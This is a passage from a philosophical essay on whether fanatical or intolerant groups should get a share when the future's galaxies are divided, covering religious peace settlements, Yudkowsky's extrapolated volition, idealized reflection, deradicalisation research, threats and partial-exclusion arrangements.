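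The record is also biased towards groups that were strong enough to sign settlements. The Catholic and Protestant rulers who made peace in 1555 both opposed tolerating the Anabaptists, and authorities of both faiths had executed many of them. The Amish and the Hutterites descend from Anabaptists, and their communities survive mainly because their ancestors emigrated. A history based only on the treaties would make the settlements look more tolerant than they were. The Cold War is a worse case of this bias, because if the Cuban crisis had ended in nuclear war, nobody would now cite divided Europe as evidence that hostile creeds can coexist.

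In every case, the peace also depended on a rough balance of power. Parties to a settlement over galaxies might have a more secure balance if defence is easier than attack in space, or no balance if one of them is far ahead when they sign. They may also never have fought one another, and would then lack the fear that made earlier rivals careful.

Dividing every reachable galaxy in advance would remove one cause of failure, since the American and Soviet cases suggest that rivals fight most over unassigned territory. It would not help if someone later discovered a way to reach more galaxies. A reference date like 1624 could stop one party from gaining territory by converting another's leaders, but it would also keep a share under its old law after most people there had stopped believing in it.

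All of these settlements could be broken, which did both harm and good. An unbreakable Edict of Nantes would have saved the Huguenots. But the Peace of Augsburg of 1555 excluded the Calvinists, and they would have stayed excluded for ever if it had been unbreakable. The peace of 1648 was better because its negotiators could learn from what had gone wrong.

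## Would ideal reflection lead these views to accept a share?

The negotiators of 1648 learned what was wrong with the 1555 Peace of Augsburg only from the Thirty Years' War. Hostile parties would do much better if they could work out such lessons beforehand. Philosophers call an imagined process of this kind idealized reflection. The question is what someone would value if she were better informed and more consistent and had time to think.

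If a theocrat would give up her claim to the whole future after reflecting in this way, refusing a share now may be a mistake by her own standards, and the other parties have a reason to give her time before they exclude anything. If reflection would leave her just as determined, waiting gains them little and may give her time to arm.

### Humanity's wishes, extrapolated

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what goal to give a superintelligent AI that would shape humanity's future. He didn't want to write his own morality into it, because he expected later generations to find some of today's ordinary practices as horrifying as slavery. He proposed that the AI predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would then act where those predicted wishes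 agree.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A doesn't help him. In a harder example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. If Fred hated Steve less, he would be horrified at his earlier plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder among the things Fred really wants.

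Yudkowsky named three measures of how a prediction of a person's reflective wishes can go wrong. "Spread" is how unpredictable those wishes are, "muddle" is how far they contradict each other, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as she is now. When the distance is large, he would let the predicted self veto a plan much more readily than propose one.

In his first version, a strong and consistent wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak and muddled wish held by 60 per cent. That rule would favour zealots, whose wishes are often strong and consistent, unless reflection changed those wishes first. He soon withdrew the rule from the starting procedure, because once every change of rules requires compromise, that requirement can hardly ever be removed.

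He also considered giving each person her own wish, which is close to a share-based settlement, and rejected it as a starting point. People who begin with a joint decision can later choose to separate, but if they begin separately, the programmers' first guess about the boundaries between their domains would be permanent.

A minority has a good reason to prefer the guaranteed share. Yudkowsky admitted that perhaps only a fifth of humanity would care about fairness, and that the other four fifths might vote to exclude that fifth, or to let anyone with a computer create and torture minds. He refused to rule this out in advance with a list of rights. He thought he would get at least three in every ten rights wrong, and guessed that humanity itself would add a bill of rights.

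The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal: nobody knows how to build it, and human values may not converge. It also notes that Yudkowsky considered his original essay on it obsolete almost as soon as he published it, because he thought he had confused a procedure for choosing a future with a description of a pleasant one.

Rivals might accept such a procedure for incompatible reasons. Yudkowsky imagines unusually cautious al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence who fear that their sins will spoil it. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew in the same position. He would ignore them if they told him to obey the Qur'an, so they tell him to consult what all of humanity would want if it were wiser. They follow the same advice themselves because they are sure that wiser people would all accept Islam.

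They have agreed to reflect, but not to share anything. They would probably switch the machine off if they saw a forecast in which everyone ended up an atheist, and Yudkowsky hopes they won't look. An agreement like this is fragile because it depends on each side expecting to win the argument.

### Changing one's values and accepting a share without changing them

Reflection could bring the theocrat to a settlement in two ways. She might conclude that God wants free worship, in which case her values have changed and she has no more reason to fight. Or she might still want every world to obey God's law but decide that a share is the best she can get. The other parties can settle with her in either case, but in the second they must worry about what she will do if her prospects improve.

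Much of what the theocrat wants may rest on beliefs about matters of fact. Someone who stopped believing that God punishes a whole town for its heretics would have less reason to mind what her neighbours did. But better information can also make people less tolerant. A person who learned that fish suffer far more than she thought might object for the first time to what her neighbours catch and eat.

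Doubt about one's own view is another reason to give something up. Suppose the theocrat could safely take every galaxy. She thinks her creed is probably true, but allows some chance that her neighbour is right. On his view, a future entirely under her law is worth nothing, but leaving 1 per cent of the galaxies to people who want to live outside her law would achieve 95 per cent of the best possible future. If she scores the best future on each view as 1, how much doubt she needs before she willingly gives up that 1 per cent depends on her creed.

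| What her creed implies about the last 1 per cent | Doubt she needs before giving it up |
|---|---|
| It adds nothing, because 99 per cent is enough | Any at all |
| It is worth as much as any other 1 per cent | About 1 per cent |
| The same, but a galaxy lost to unbelievers is also nine times as bad as one of hers is good | About 10 per cent |
| Without it, the rest is worthless | About 51 per cent |
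| Losing it is infinitely bad | Complete disbelief |

So a little doubt makes someone with an ordinary linear creed much more willing to share, but has almost no effect on someone with an all-or-nothing one. The result also depends on the neighbour's view and on scoring both views from 0 to 1, which favours modest views. If the neighbour's view were linear too, she would keep everything until she thought he was more likely to be right than she was. Still, a concession made out of doubt should last longer than a truce, because she makes it when she has nothing to fear.

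Foresight can help the theocrat reach a settlement even if her values and her certainty stay the same. In the earlier bargaining model, both sides were intolerant and A's true chance of winning was 30 per cent. Suppose A is the theocrat and believes that God will give her an even chance. She will demand at least 48 per cent of the galaxies, but B will concede at most 32 per cent. Once she learns the true odds, she will accept 28 per cent, so they can settle.

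Better forecasts don't remove the commitment problem, and they make it worse if both sides can see that she will be much stronger in a century. They also give her no reason to value a share if her view is all-or-nothing.

### Reasons to expect no change

Fred, in Yudkowsky's example, wanted to be less hateful. Althaus and colleagues argue that ideological fanatics, who are absolutely certain of their beliefs and hate outsiders, imagine their better selves as more devout, with fewer doubts and a firmer will. Extrapolating their wish to be better people would then strengthen the traits that make them hard to live beside.

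Some people who aren't fanatics also distrust open-ended reflection. Forethought suggests that many people would accept reflection only if it couldn't lead them away from a religion, environmentalism or an overriding concern for human beings. Politicians similarly choose advisers to help them carry out their programme, not to tell them that its aims are wrong. Others may see the person they would become after reflection as a stranger. You might buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspect that, after many years of earnest moral thought, you would no longer think they deserved one more than anyone else did.

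Even someone entirely open to changing their values might not change them after ideal reflection. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains as other people do, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational. Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies that if such a man's values are fully consistent and he has all the facts, he is making no mistake that he could discover by reflecting. Street calls people like him "ideally coherent eccentrics".

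*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog reply to Street, discusses a version of the case in which the man's indifference disappears at midnight and he spends Tuesday bitterly regretting the operation he arranged. As Street had pointed out, his earlier and later selves are then in effect at war. A zealot who will regret her crusade has the same conflict, and reflection can help her by letting her consider the regret in advance. It can't help Hare's consistent Nazi in this way, because he would regret nothing.

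Street argues only that such people are possible, not that they are common. She thought a perfectly coherent eccentric would be much stranger than any human being we know. Real people who do terrible things usually also love someone, resent unfairness or want others to think well of them, and reflection can start from those attachments. The theocrat is probably more like Fred than like the man in Parfit's example. But this isn't guaranteed, and a community able to design its children's minds could make coherent eccentrics on purpose.

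### Why reflection may push people apart

Reflection may also move people further apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral views to walkers who set out from the same spot. The walkers are still close together after ten metres, whatever direction each has taken, but after a hundred miles even slight differences in direction have put them far apart. On this picture, people today agree as much as they do partly because they have done so little moral thinking.

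Their main argument is about what they call free parameters, questions that neither the facts nor consistency can settle. Two people who both become classical utilitarians and want to fill the universe with happiness would still have to decide which experiences count as the happiest, including experiences nobody has yet had, and what kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. If there is no moral truth to guide them, they have little reason to reach the same answers. Even if their answers differ only slightly, each may consider most of what the other builds nearly worthless.

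The outcome of reflection also depends on how someone reflects. When two of her convictions conflict, she has to decide which to keep. She also has to decide how much weight to give a simple theory that contradicts her intuitions, and how far to let an argument move her from her initial views. Two people with the same starting values could make these decisions differently and reach very different conclusions.

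Convergence is more likely if there are moral truths for everyone to discover. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would be enough, because the truth might strike most people as alien, and they could believe it without caring about it. Or, if believing a moral truth does motivate people, they might avoid learning it, as some people avoid hearing how much they ought to give to charity.

This is a strong reason to doubt that everyone would agree, but a weaker reason to doubt that they would share. Catholics and Lutherans still disagree about the Mass, yet they live in the same towns. To divide the future, people need to agree on boundaries and a few limits, but they can differ about everything they do within them. They would hardly need to divide it if reflection gave them all the same values.

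In the same essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill also say that reflection aided by superintelligence, like great wealth, might make linear views more common, which would be more troubling for a settlement. Suppose two groups of equal weight divide 20 billion galaxies by the Nash formula. If one group needs a single galaxy and the other has a linear view, both get nearly everything they want. If reflection makes the first group's view linear too, each gets half the galaxies and half of what it could have hoped for.

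Nobody has refused a share in that case, but there is much less to gain from agreeing. For this reason, Forethought points out, the same bargaining procedure can give very different results at different times. The linear group would like to sign a contract early, while its neighbours are still content with little. The neighbours might do better to wait until they know what they want, especially if the contract is permanent.

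### Whose reflection counts?

In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value. He had been attracted to it, but came to doubt that any one idealization has the authority the view needs. To know all the relevant facts, a person might need a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines meeting such a version of himself, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of reflected light and can't explain why to anyone with a human brain. In this scenario, Carlsmith can create either that world or one full of happy puppies. If he had gone through the same changes as his enlarged self, he would have agreed with it, but he would also have agreed with many other beings if he had gone through theirs.

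More ordinary cases raise the same doubt. Suppose that a novel containing no falsehoods turns most altruists who read it into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether her ideal self would have read the book. Her answer determines whether becoming an egoist would count as discovering her values or damaging them. The order of experiences may also matter, since a book that changes someone at twenty might not change her at forty.

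Carlsmith concludes that a person has to choose how much authority to give her hypothetical selves. In a settlement, then, the other parties can't bind the theocrat by announcing that her wiser self has agreed. Yudkowsky took a similar view of dealings between humans. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to know Fred's deeper wishes better than Fred does.

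### A theocrat under three procedures

The result can depend on the reflection procedure chosen. A theocrat might follow a scripture that forbids her to doubt that God revealed it, commands believers to bring every world under God's law, and teaches that worship offered out of fear is worthless. She might also believe that worlds without the law soon collapse into misery and that God will give her armies an even chance against a stronger enemy.

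An adviser tells her only facts that both sides could check in the same way, namely that worlds without the law are doing well and that her chance of winning is 30 per cent. She used to think her neighbours' galaxies were nine times as bad as her own are good, and now she thinks they are only four times as bad. In the bargaining model, the smallest share she will accept falls from 48 per cent to 26 per cent. She can sign, but only as a truce, because she is still commanded to bring every world under the law.

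The adviser could also tell her whether God revealed the scripture. If God didn't, her creed loses its basis, and if he did, her neighbours have to change instead. Either answer would end the dispute, but the parties would first have to agree on who may certify it. An adviser who assumed the answer would be begging the question, which was the theocrat's earlier complaint.

**Facts and consistency.** She must now reconcile the command to impose the law with the teaching that fearful worship is worthless. She might give up force and become what Nozick called a missionary utopian. Or she might decide, with Augustine, that frightened people can come to believe willingly. Both positions are consistent, so which one she reaches depends on how much weight she gives each passage, and the demand for consistency doesn't settle that.

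**If she uses only methods she endorses**, she prays, studies the scripture and consults her clergy. She treats evidence against the revelation as a test of her faith. This is the case Althaus and colleagues have in mind, and she may well finish more certain than she began.

But reflection under an authority can change a creed when the authority changes its mind. The Second Vatican Council used methods that Catholics accepted to give up the claim that force should serve the faith. Forethought describes a less admirable case. In 1890, after intense pressure from the United States government, the president of the Mormon Church, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation that the Church should prohibit polygamy, which had been a defining practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Members who would never have doubted a revelation could accept the change because it came as a new revelation.

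The theocrat's neighbours might therefore do better to talk to her clergy than to argue with her about the origins of her scripture. The last of these procedures is the only one she is likely to regard as her own reflection. But her neighbours have the least reason to trust it, because another revelation could withdraw the permission.

### Evidence from people who changed their minds

Nobody has observed ideal reflection, but psychologists have tested how people with firm beliefs respond to good counter-arguments. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions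 to argue against that particular evidence. A control group discussed something unrelated.

Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. About a quarter of the believers dropped below the midpoint of the scale. Belief fell even among people who said the theory was important to their worldview. A fact-checker who examined 128 of the model's claims rated one misleading and none false.

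In *Just the Facts* (2025), the same researchers varied the model's instructions to find out why this worked. The effect largely disappeared when they stopped the model from using facts and evidence, and changes to its manner mattered much less. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (Esther Boissin and colleagues, 2025) reported that the conversations also worked on people who thought they were writing to a human expert. These results support the idea that some firmly held beliefs rest on factual errors that people will correct when somebody takes their reasons seriously.

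A later experiment casts some doubt on that conclusion. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The researchers told GPT-4o to argue against the theory with some participants and for it with others, and it raised belief about as much as it lowered it. GPT-4o was much less effective at promoting the theories when told to use only accurate information, and a second conversation could reverse the increase in belief. So a change of mind after a persuasive conversation isn't evidence of better reflection unless we know that the arguments were honest.

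These conversations were also far from ideal reflection. They lasted minutes, dealt with one belief each, and involved volunteers who had agreed to talk. Most of the original believers still thought their theory more likely true than not. Most importantly, evidence can contradict a claim about who killed President Kennedy but not a command to convert the universe. The experiments are therefore relevant to the theocrat's belief that godless worlds collapse, but hardly relevant to what she would want if such worlds survived.

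Having opponents talk to each other comes closer to testing Yudkowsky's idea of growing up together. In September 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 randomly selected American voters to a hotel in Texas for a long-weekend event called "America in One Room". Participants read balanced briefing papers, met in small moderated groups and questioned experts from both sides. A control group of more than 800 answered the same surveys at home.

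*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin and colleagues, 2021) reports that opinions moved furthest on some of the most divisive proposals. Support among Republicans for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to come back fell from 79 per cent to 40. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62 per cent to 21. Each party's supporters also rated the other party about 13 points more warmly than before on a 100-point scale.

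*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024) reports a second survey of both groups, taken about a year later. The participants were still more engaged in politics than the control group, and they voted differently. That is impressive for one weekend. But the participants were ordinary voters, and few can have been ideological fanatics. People who believed their opponents served the devil might have declined the invitation. The participants were also discussing policies on which compromise was possible.

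The result depends heavily on who takes part. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie gathered about sixty people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, and had them discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with people from their own city. Afterwards, the liberals' private opinions were more liberal, the conservatives' were more conservative, and opinions within each group were more alike. A theocrat who reflects only with her clergy is in a similar position, as is a community that withdraws to its own galaxy and plans to reflect there.

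Research on people who have left extremist groups covers convictions much closer to the theocrat's. In *Why They Leave*, Mary Beth Altier and colleagues (2017) analysed 87 autobiographical accounts by former members of terrorist groups. The writers more often blamed disappointment with the group's strategy, quarrels with its leaders or members, dislike of their daily tasks and exhaustion than loss of faith in the cause. Many had stopped fighting without changing their aims, and a settlement strictly requires only that they stop fighting. But the sample includes only people who survived and wrote about their experience, and they left mostly because of life inside the group. A theocrat whose galaxy is well run might never be disappointed in that way.

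Programmes that try to change beliefs have had some success. In *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (2018), David Webber and colleagues studied former Tamil Tigers, a separatist group that Sri Lanka's army defeated in 2009. Over a year, extremism fell more among detainees who received a full programme of education, job training and counselling than among those who received a minimal one. But the researchers did not assign detainees to the programmes at random, and the detainees had an obvious reason to give the answers their captors wanted to hear. The effects of the programme are also hard to separate from those of the Tigers' recent defeat.

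Even a sincere change of values may be incomplete. Pete Simi and colleagues (2017) interviewed 89 former white supremacists in the United States for *Addicted to Hate*. Many had rejected the ideology years earlier and were ashamed of it, yet they described sudden surges of the old hatred they didn't want and couldn't always control. One of them might sincerely promise to leave his neighbours alone and still be wise to ask for a settlement that would make the promise hard to break.

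## What inclusion costs and what exclusion costs

Some people will hold hostile views however much they reflect, and the parties to a settlement must decide whether to include them. If included, they get resources and votes that they may use to do harm. Excluding them makes them enemies and may shut out someone who was right.

### Threats

An ordinary trade leaves each side at least as well off, by its own standards, as if the two had never met, but a threat may not. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't care at all. She can threaten to mistreat a vast number of them unless he hands over resources, which she will spend on something he considers worthless. Whether he hands over the resources or refuses and the animals may suffer, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

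Threats can do great damage even if people rarely carry them out, because on many views bad things count for more than good ones. Suppose people use 99 per cent of all galaxies well and spend the other 1 per cent on carrying out threats. If a galaxy used for harm is as bad as a well-used galaxy is good, the future keeps 98 per cent of its possible value. If it is ten times as bad, the future keeps 89 per cent. If it is a hundred times as bad, the future is slightly worse than an empty universe. Even a view that isn't pessimistic can give harm this much weight because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, terrible things may take fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for them.

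Someone who adds up goods and bads together, weighs them equally and puts an upper limit on the total has little to fear, since the remaining goods may still bring her close to the limit. If she instead tallies them separately, with an equal limit on each, she is much worse off, because a large civilisation will probably reach both limits and leave her with a total of zero. If she sets no limit on bads, the total keeps falling with every threat someone carries out.

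Threats do harm even when nobody carries them out, because the victims give up resources to avoid them. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with the correct moral view would be less willing to threaten others. If so, resources would gradually pass from them to the less scrupulous. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future*, a short summary of the same essay, MacAskill adds that groups might change their own values or bind themselves by contract to make their threats believable. He thinks that if nobody can prevent this, the future could be "worse than nothing".

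The obvious remedy is a law against threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that rival groups would all accept and obey it. Such a law would also be hard to write, because a court would have to know people's motives to tell extortion from fair trade. Suppose an intolerant party pays her neighbour to give up a practice she hates. This is a fair trade if he would otherwise have kept up the practice, but extortion if he took it up so that she would pay him to stop.

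Another approach, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017, is to make threats less harmful when someone carries them out. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes it for AI agents that bargain on a person's behalf. Bob would give his agent a second goal, such as preventing some harmless act, and make it care about that goal as much as it cares about the animals. Alice would have no reason to resist this, because she could threaten the harmless act instead and expect the same payment. If the talks then failed, no animal would suffer.

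She also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat unless Bob makes his agent a little less willing to give in to threats against animals. This change is risky if she doesn't notice the second goal. She must also believe that the agent really has that goal, and Bob still loses whatever the agent pays her.

Excluding Alice from the settlement would stop her threats only if it also took away her power to carry them out. If she still has a fleet but no share, she can threaten Bob as easily as before and has less to lose.

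### Bans on what a minority values most

Admitting a party may also give it a say in what everyone else can do. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that under majority rule, most people might ban something they don't particularly want but that a minority values above everything else. MacAskill compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good could arguably see them as a ban on the best things money can buy. (The comparison is loose, since governments also ban these drugs because they can be dangerous, which a hedonist would care about too.)

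Suppose 90 per cent of voters find the idea of minds designed for constant bliss faintly disgusting. By their standards, banning such minds would improve the future by 1 per cent of the best they could hope for. The other 10 per cent would lose 90 per cent of the best they could hope for. The ban would pass by nine votes to one. But if the planner scores the future from 0 to 1 on each view and weights each view by its share of voters, the majority gains 0.009 and the minority loses 0.09, ten times as much.

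Each intolerant party that joins may want to forbid a list of things. Althaus and colleagues mention an Islamic study group in Saudi Arabia in the 1990s that banned *The Smurfs*, partly because its members thought the cartoon promoted witchcraft. People with long lists might regard blissful digital minds as an abomination. They would probably be a minority, but Althaus and colleagues worry that such a minority could bargain for harmful concessions by voting as a bloc.

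Requiring a supermajority for every decision would make this harder, but it could also let a small group block outcomes that nearly everyone else would find very good. The parties could instead require a supermajority only for new bans. That would protect the blissful minds, but it would also protect any cruel practice the parties hadn't thought to forbid at the start.

### How many people would create a hell?

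The worst thing an admitted party could do with its share may be to punish people for ever. To find out how many people would want this, Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met their criteria. These included passing two attention checks, saying that they had answered honestly, and avoiding contradictions such as saying that 80 per cent of people deserve extremely happy lives and 60 per cent deserve unbearable pain for ever.

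The researchers asked participants whether, if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering for ever. They counted someone who agreed as a supporter only if that person also answered "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves unbearable pain for ever. By this measure, 11 to 14 per cent of participants in the United States, Britain and Pakistan were supporters, as were 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Two differently worded questions about creating a system of eternal punishment gave similar or slightly lower figures.

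The researchers urge caution about these results. People answer abstract hypothetical questions unreliably, and some may have read this one as asking only whether they disapprove of evil. The participants came from paid online panels that don't represent their countries, and translation may explain some of the differences between countries. Many people also answered inconsistently. In Pakistan, 51 per cent of those analysed agreed that we should create hell, but only 25 per cent also chose "forever", and 10.5 per cent gave all three answers. Of the original Pakistani participants, 13 per cent met the inclusion criteria.

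The combined measure is a sensible guard against careless answers, since someone clicking at random would seldom give all three. But it can't show what people would do if they had the power. A person who ticks a box in a survey might be horrified to see the punishment carried out. Althaus and colleagues reply that very advanced AI could make acting on a wish almost as easy as answering a question about it, so a person might never have to see the result.

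If only a tenth of these supporters meant what they said, that tenth would still be more than 1 per cent of the participants in every country. Excluding a few notorious movements would not exclude them, because they came from the general public, which in China is mostly atheist or agnostic. Religion would also be a poor way to identify them. Althaus and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has proposed building a hell, and most believers would think it blasphemous to take over God's judgment. A ban on the practice would therefore address the problem more directly than a ban on any creed.

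### A party with nothing to lose

A party that gets nothing from a settlement has more reason to fight it. Suppose, as in the earlier bargaining model, that fighting reduces the excluded party's payoff by 0.2. If she doesn't mind what the others do, she will fight only if her chance of winning is above 20 per cent. If she thinks a galaxy in their hands is nine times as bad as a galaxy in her own hands is good, she will fight if her chance is above 2 per cent.

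Giving her 5 per cent of the galaxies raises these limits to 25 and 7 per cent. A small share can therefore keep the peace with a weak but intolerant party, although it won't satisfy one that is likely to win.

Exclusion may also give her less to lose by fighting, because she has no share to put at risk. Althaus and colleagues observe that people who believe others have violated something sacred may think things can't get any worse, and will then take almost any risk to change them. The other parties can safely exclude someone like that only if they are strong enough to defeat her and expect to stay that strong.

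### The excluded view might be right

Even if exclusion is safe, it may be a moral mistake. From 1836 to 1844, the United States House of Representatives set aside petitions against slavery without debating them. Abolitionists kept their citizenship and could still vote, but the House refused to hear their view. The rule won abolitionists allies who cared more about the right to petition than about slavery, and it also kept the House from discussing the greatest wrong in the country.

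Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that much moral progress has come from mistreated groups who organised, protested and went on strike. Enslaved people, for example, could resist and speak for themselves, and some who escaped became leading abolitionists. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this can correct every moral mistake, because chickens can't protest and people could design digital minds that never complain about how they are treated.

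If such beings matter, they depend on a few intolerant outsiders to make their case, and most people find those outsiders' views strange. An assembly that excluded these outsiders might never hear the case again, because the victims could not make it themselves.

This is a good reason to hear a wide range of views, but Althaus and colleagues deny that it extends to ideological fanatics. Others can learn from someone with odd values who weighs evidence and answers objections. A fanatic who is certain of everything and wants to silence dissent would make the discussion worse and might make the truth harder to find. Still, a rigid and hateful person can be the first to notice a real wrong. Others could investigate her claim without letting her run the discussion.

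### Who else could be called a fanatic?

Exclusion also requires someone to decide which parties are dangerous. Suppose 50 of 1,000 parties are dangerous, and the judges correctly classify 90% of each group. They will exclude 45 dangerous parties and 95 harmless ones. More of the excluded parties are harmless because there are so many more harmless parties to misjudge.

Those who judge which views to exclude are likely to do worse if they have enemies of their own. In Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, the army and allied militias killed between 500,000 and a million people they labelled communists. Many had only joined a trade union or a peasants' association linked to the Communist Party. The United States, which saw itself as defending freedom against a totalitarian enemy, encouraged the killings.

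Some critics conclude that liberal societies are dangerous too. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno argued that reason can serve domination when it becomes a mere tool for calculation and control.

Althaus and colleagues defend liberal democracy by pointing to its record. By their count, totalitarian regimes were responsible for 60 per cent of deaths from mass violence since 1800, and democracies for less than 3 per cent. They admit they are unsure about many of their classifications. The count also leaves out unintended famines, which makes the British Empire's record look better, and counting by type of regime can miss a government's role in encouraging killings abroad. The figures are fairly good evidence that people are safer under liberal institutions, but weaker evidence that liberals can be trusted to decide whom to exclude.

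The same accusation has been made against longtermism, the view that what matters most is how our actions affect the very distant future. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* calls it a secular religion with "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe". The article quotes a calculation by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill that, if 10^14 people are still to come, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. It argues that this reasoning can excuse terrible harm to people alive now. It also claims that longtermists tolerate little dissent. Its author says that three colleagues backed out of joint work because of pressure from longtermists.

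The charge about calculation is more serious, since one writer's experience is weak evidence about a whole movement. But Althaus and colleagues see concern for large numbers of people as arguably part of taking morality seriously. In their view, fanatics lack humility, concern for those who disagree with them, and limits on what they will do. They also concede that effective altruism, a movement many longtermists belong to, could become fanatical.

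Moorhouse and MacAskill answer a related worry, that someone who expects few others ever to share her values should grab as much power as she can. Suppose she has a billionth of the world's power. If people's values never converge, spending her life increasing that power a hundredfold might add about a millionth of the value the future would have if she ruled everything. If many people's values would converge, she could do as much good by raising humanity's chance of survival by a thousandth of a percentage point, assuming that futures in which humanity survives achieve a tenth of their possible value on average. They think she could do more good than that, and conclude that she should act mainly on the assumption that values will converge, and that seeking power isn't the best way to help.

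This is a reasonable answer for most people, but Moorhouse and MacAskill make an exception for anyone who could enormously increase their own power, and those are the people critics of longtermism have most reason to fear. A settlement that limited what every member could do would offer better protection than an argument the most powerful members might not accept.

### Is a small share better than an empty one?

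Suppose the other parties think a view has a 3 per cent chance of being right. (Someone who doubts that there are moral truths could read this as the chance that she would accept the view after careful reflection.) They can give its followers 5 per cent of all resources or leave that 5 per cent unused. If the view is right, each unit its followers use is worth 1. If it is wrong, there is a 10 per cent chance that they use their share for harm, which is ten times as bad as a good use is good. Otherwise their share is worth nothing. On average, the share is then worth:

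0.05 × (0.03 × 1 − 0.97 × 0.10 × 10) = 0.05 × (0.03 − 0.97) = −0.047

An unused share is worth 0, so leaving it empty would be better. If the others could ban every harmful use and enforce the ban perfectly, the share would be worth 0.05 × 0.03 = +0.0015, and giving it to the view's followers would be slightly better than leaving it empty. These numbers are invented, and changing them can reverse the result.

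| Assumption | Value of the share |
|---|---|
| As above, with no ban | −0.047 |
| The view has a 60% chance of being right, with no ban | +0.010 |
| A ban prevents 90% of the harm | −0.003 |
| A ban prevents 99% of the harm | +0.001 |
| A ban prevents all the harm | +0.0015 |
| A ban prevents all the harm, but also everything the view is right about | 0 |

The size of the share does not affect whether it is worth giving, because a share of 1 per cent would do a fifth as much good or harm as a share of 5 per cent. For a share of any size to be better than leaving it empty, a ban would have to prevent about 97 per cent of the expected harm, which would be hard for inspectors to achieve in distant galaxies.

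Better inspectors can't solve the problem in the last row. The parties who write a ban use their own values to decide what counts as harm, so they can't rule out banning something good. Suppose slaveholders had offered abolitionists a territory of their own on condition that they sent back anyone who escaped to it. The slaveholders saw sheltering runaways as theft, so they would have thought this a reasonable ban on a harmful use. But it would have forbidden much of what the abolitionists were right to do.

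Leaving the resources unused is also a weak alternative to compare against. If the others could give them to a different view with a 60 per cent chance of being right and no risk of harm, they would be worth 0.03, twenty times as much as under the perfect ban. The case for giving the unlikely view a share would then depend mostly on keeping the peace. Suppose a war would destroy 0.2 of value on the same scale. Each percentage point that exclusion added to the risk of war would reduce the expected value by 0.002, more than the 0.0015 that the share is worth under the perfect ban. But giving the view's followers an unrestricted share to avoid that added risk would be worthwhile only if exclusion raised the risk by more than 23 percentage points.

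### Partial exclusion

Althaus and colleagues point out that the parties don't have to choose between full membership and none. People can take part in a discussion without being free to choose any outcome, and the parties can make many small decisions over time. The others could exclude a party altogether, but they could also give it a share and ban certain uses, let it speak without a veto, or reserve a share for it and admit it later.

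| Arrangement | Reason to fight | Harm in its own share | Bans on what others value | Loss if the view is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | Strong | Avoided while it stays out | Avoided | Almost total |
| Share with banned uses | Weaker, unless it mainly wants a banned use | Avoided if the ban works | Avoided if it has no vote on other shares | Whatever the ban forbids |
| Voice without a veto | Still strong, because it has no share | Avoided | It can propose them but can't block a decision to get them | Smaller if others will listen |
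| Delayed entry | Depends on whether it trusts the promise | Postponed | Postponed | Temporary, if the others keep their word |

A share of the future with some uses banned suits people who want many things, only a few of which are terrible. Someone who only wants to punish sinners gains little from such a share, so she has almost as much reason to fight as if she had none. Althaus and colleagues think the most important ban would be on deliberately causing any sentient being extreme suffering against its will. If that ban applies to everyone, nobody has to decide who is a fanatic before enforcing it. To be even-handed, Althaus and colleagues would also generally forbid acts that are extremely bad by the fanatics' own standards, such as burning holy books for no good reason.

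Letting a group speak without giving it a veto takes little away from the other parties and gives them a chance to discover their own mistakes. It would have let the abolitionists make their case in the House, but it would not have freed anyone until enough members agreed. It also gives a hateful movement a platform for recruiting.

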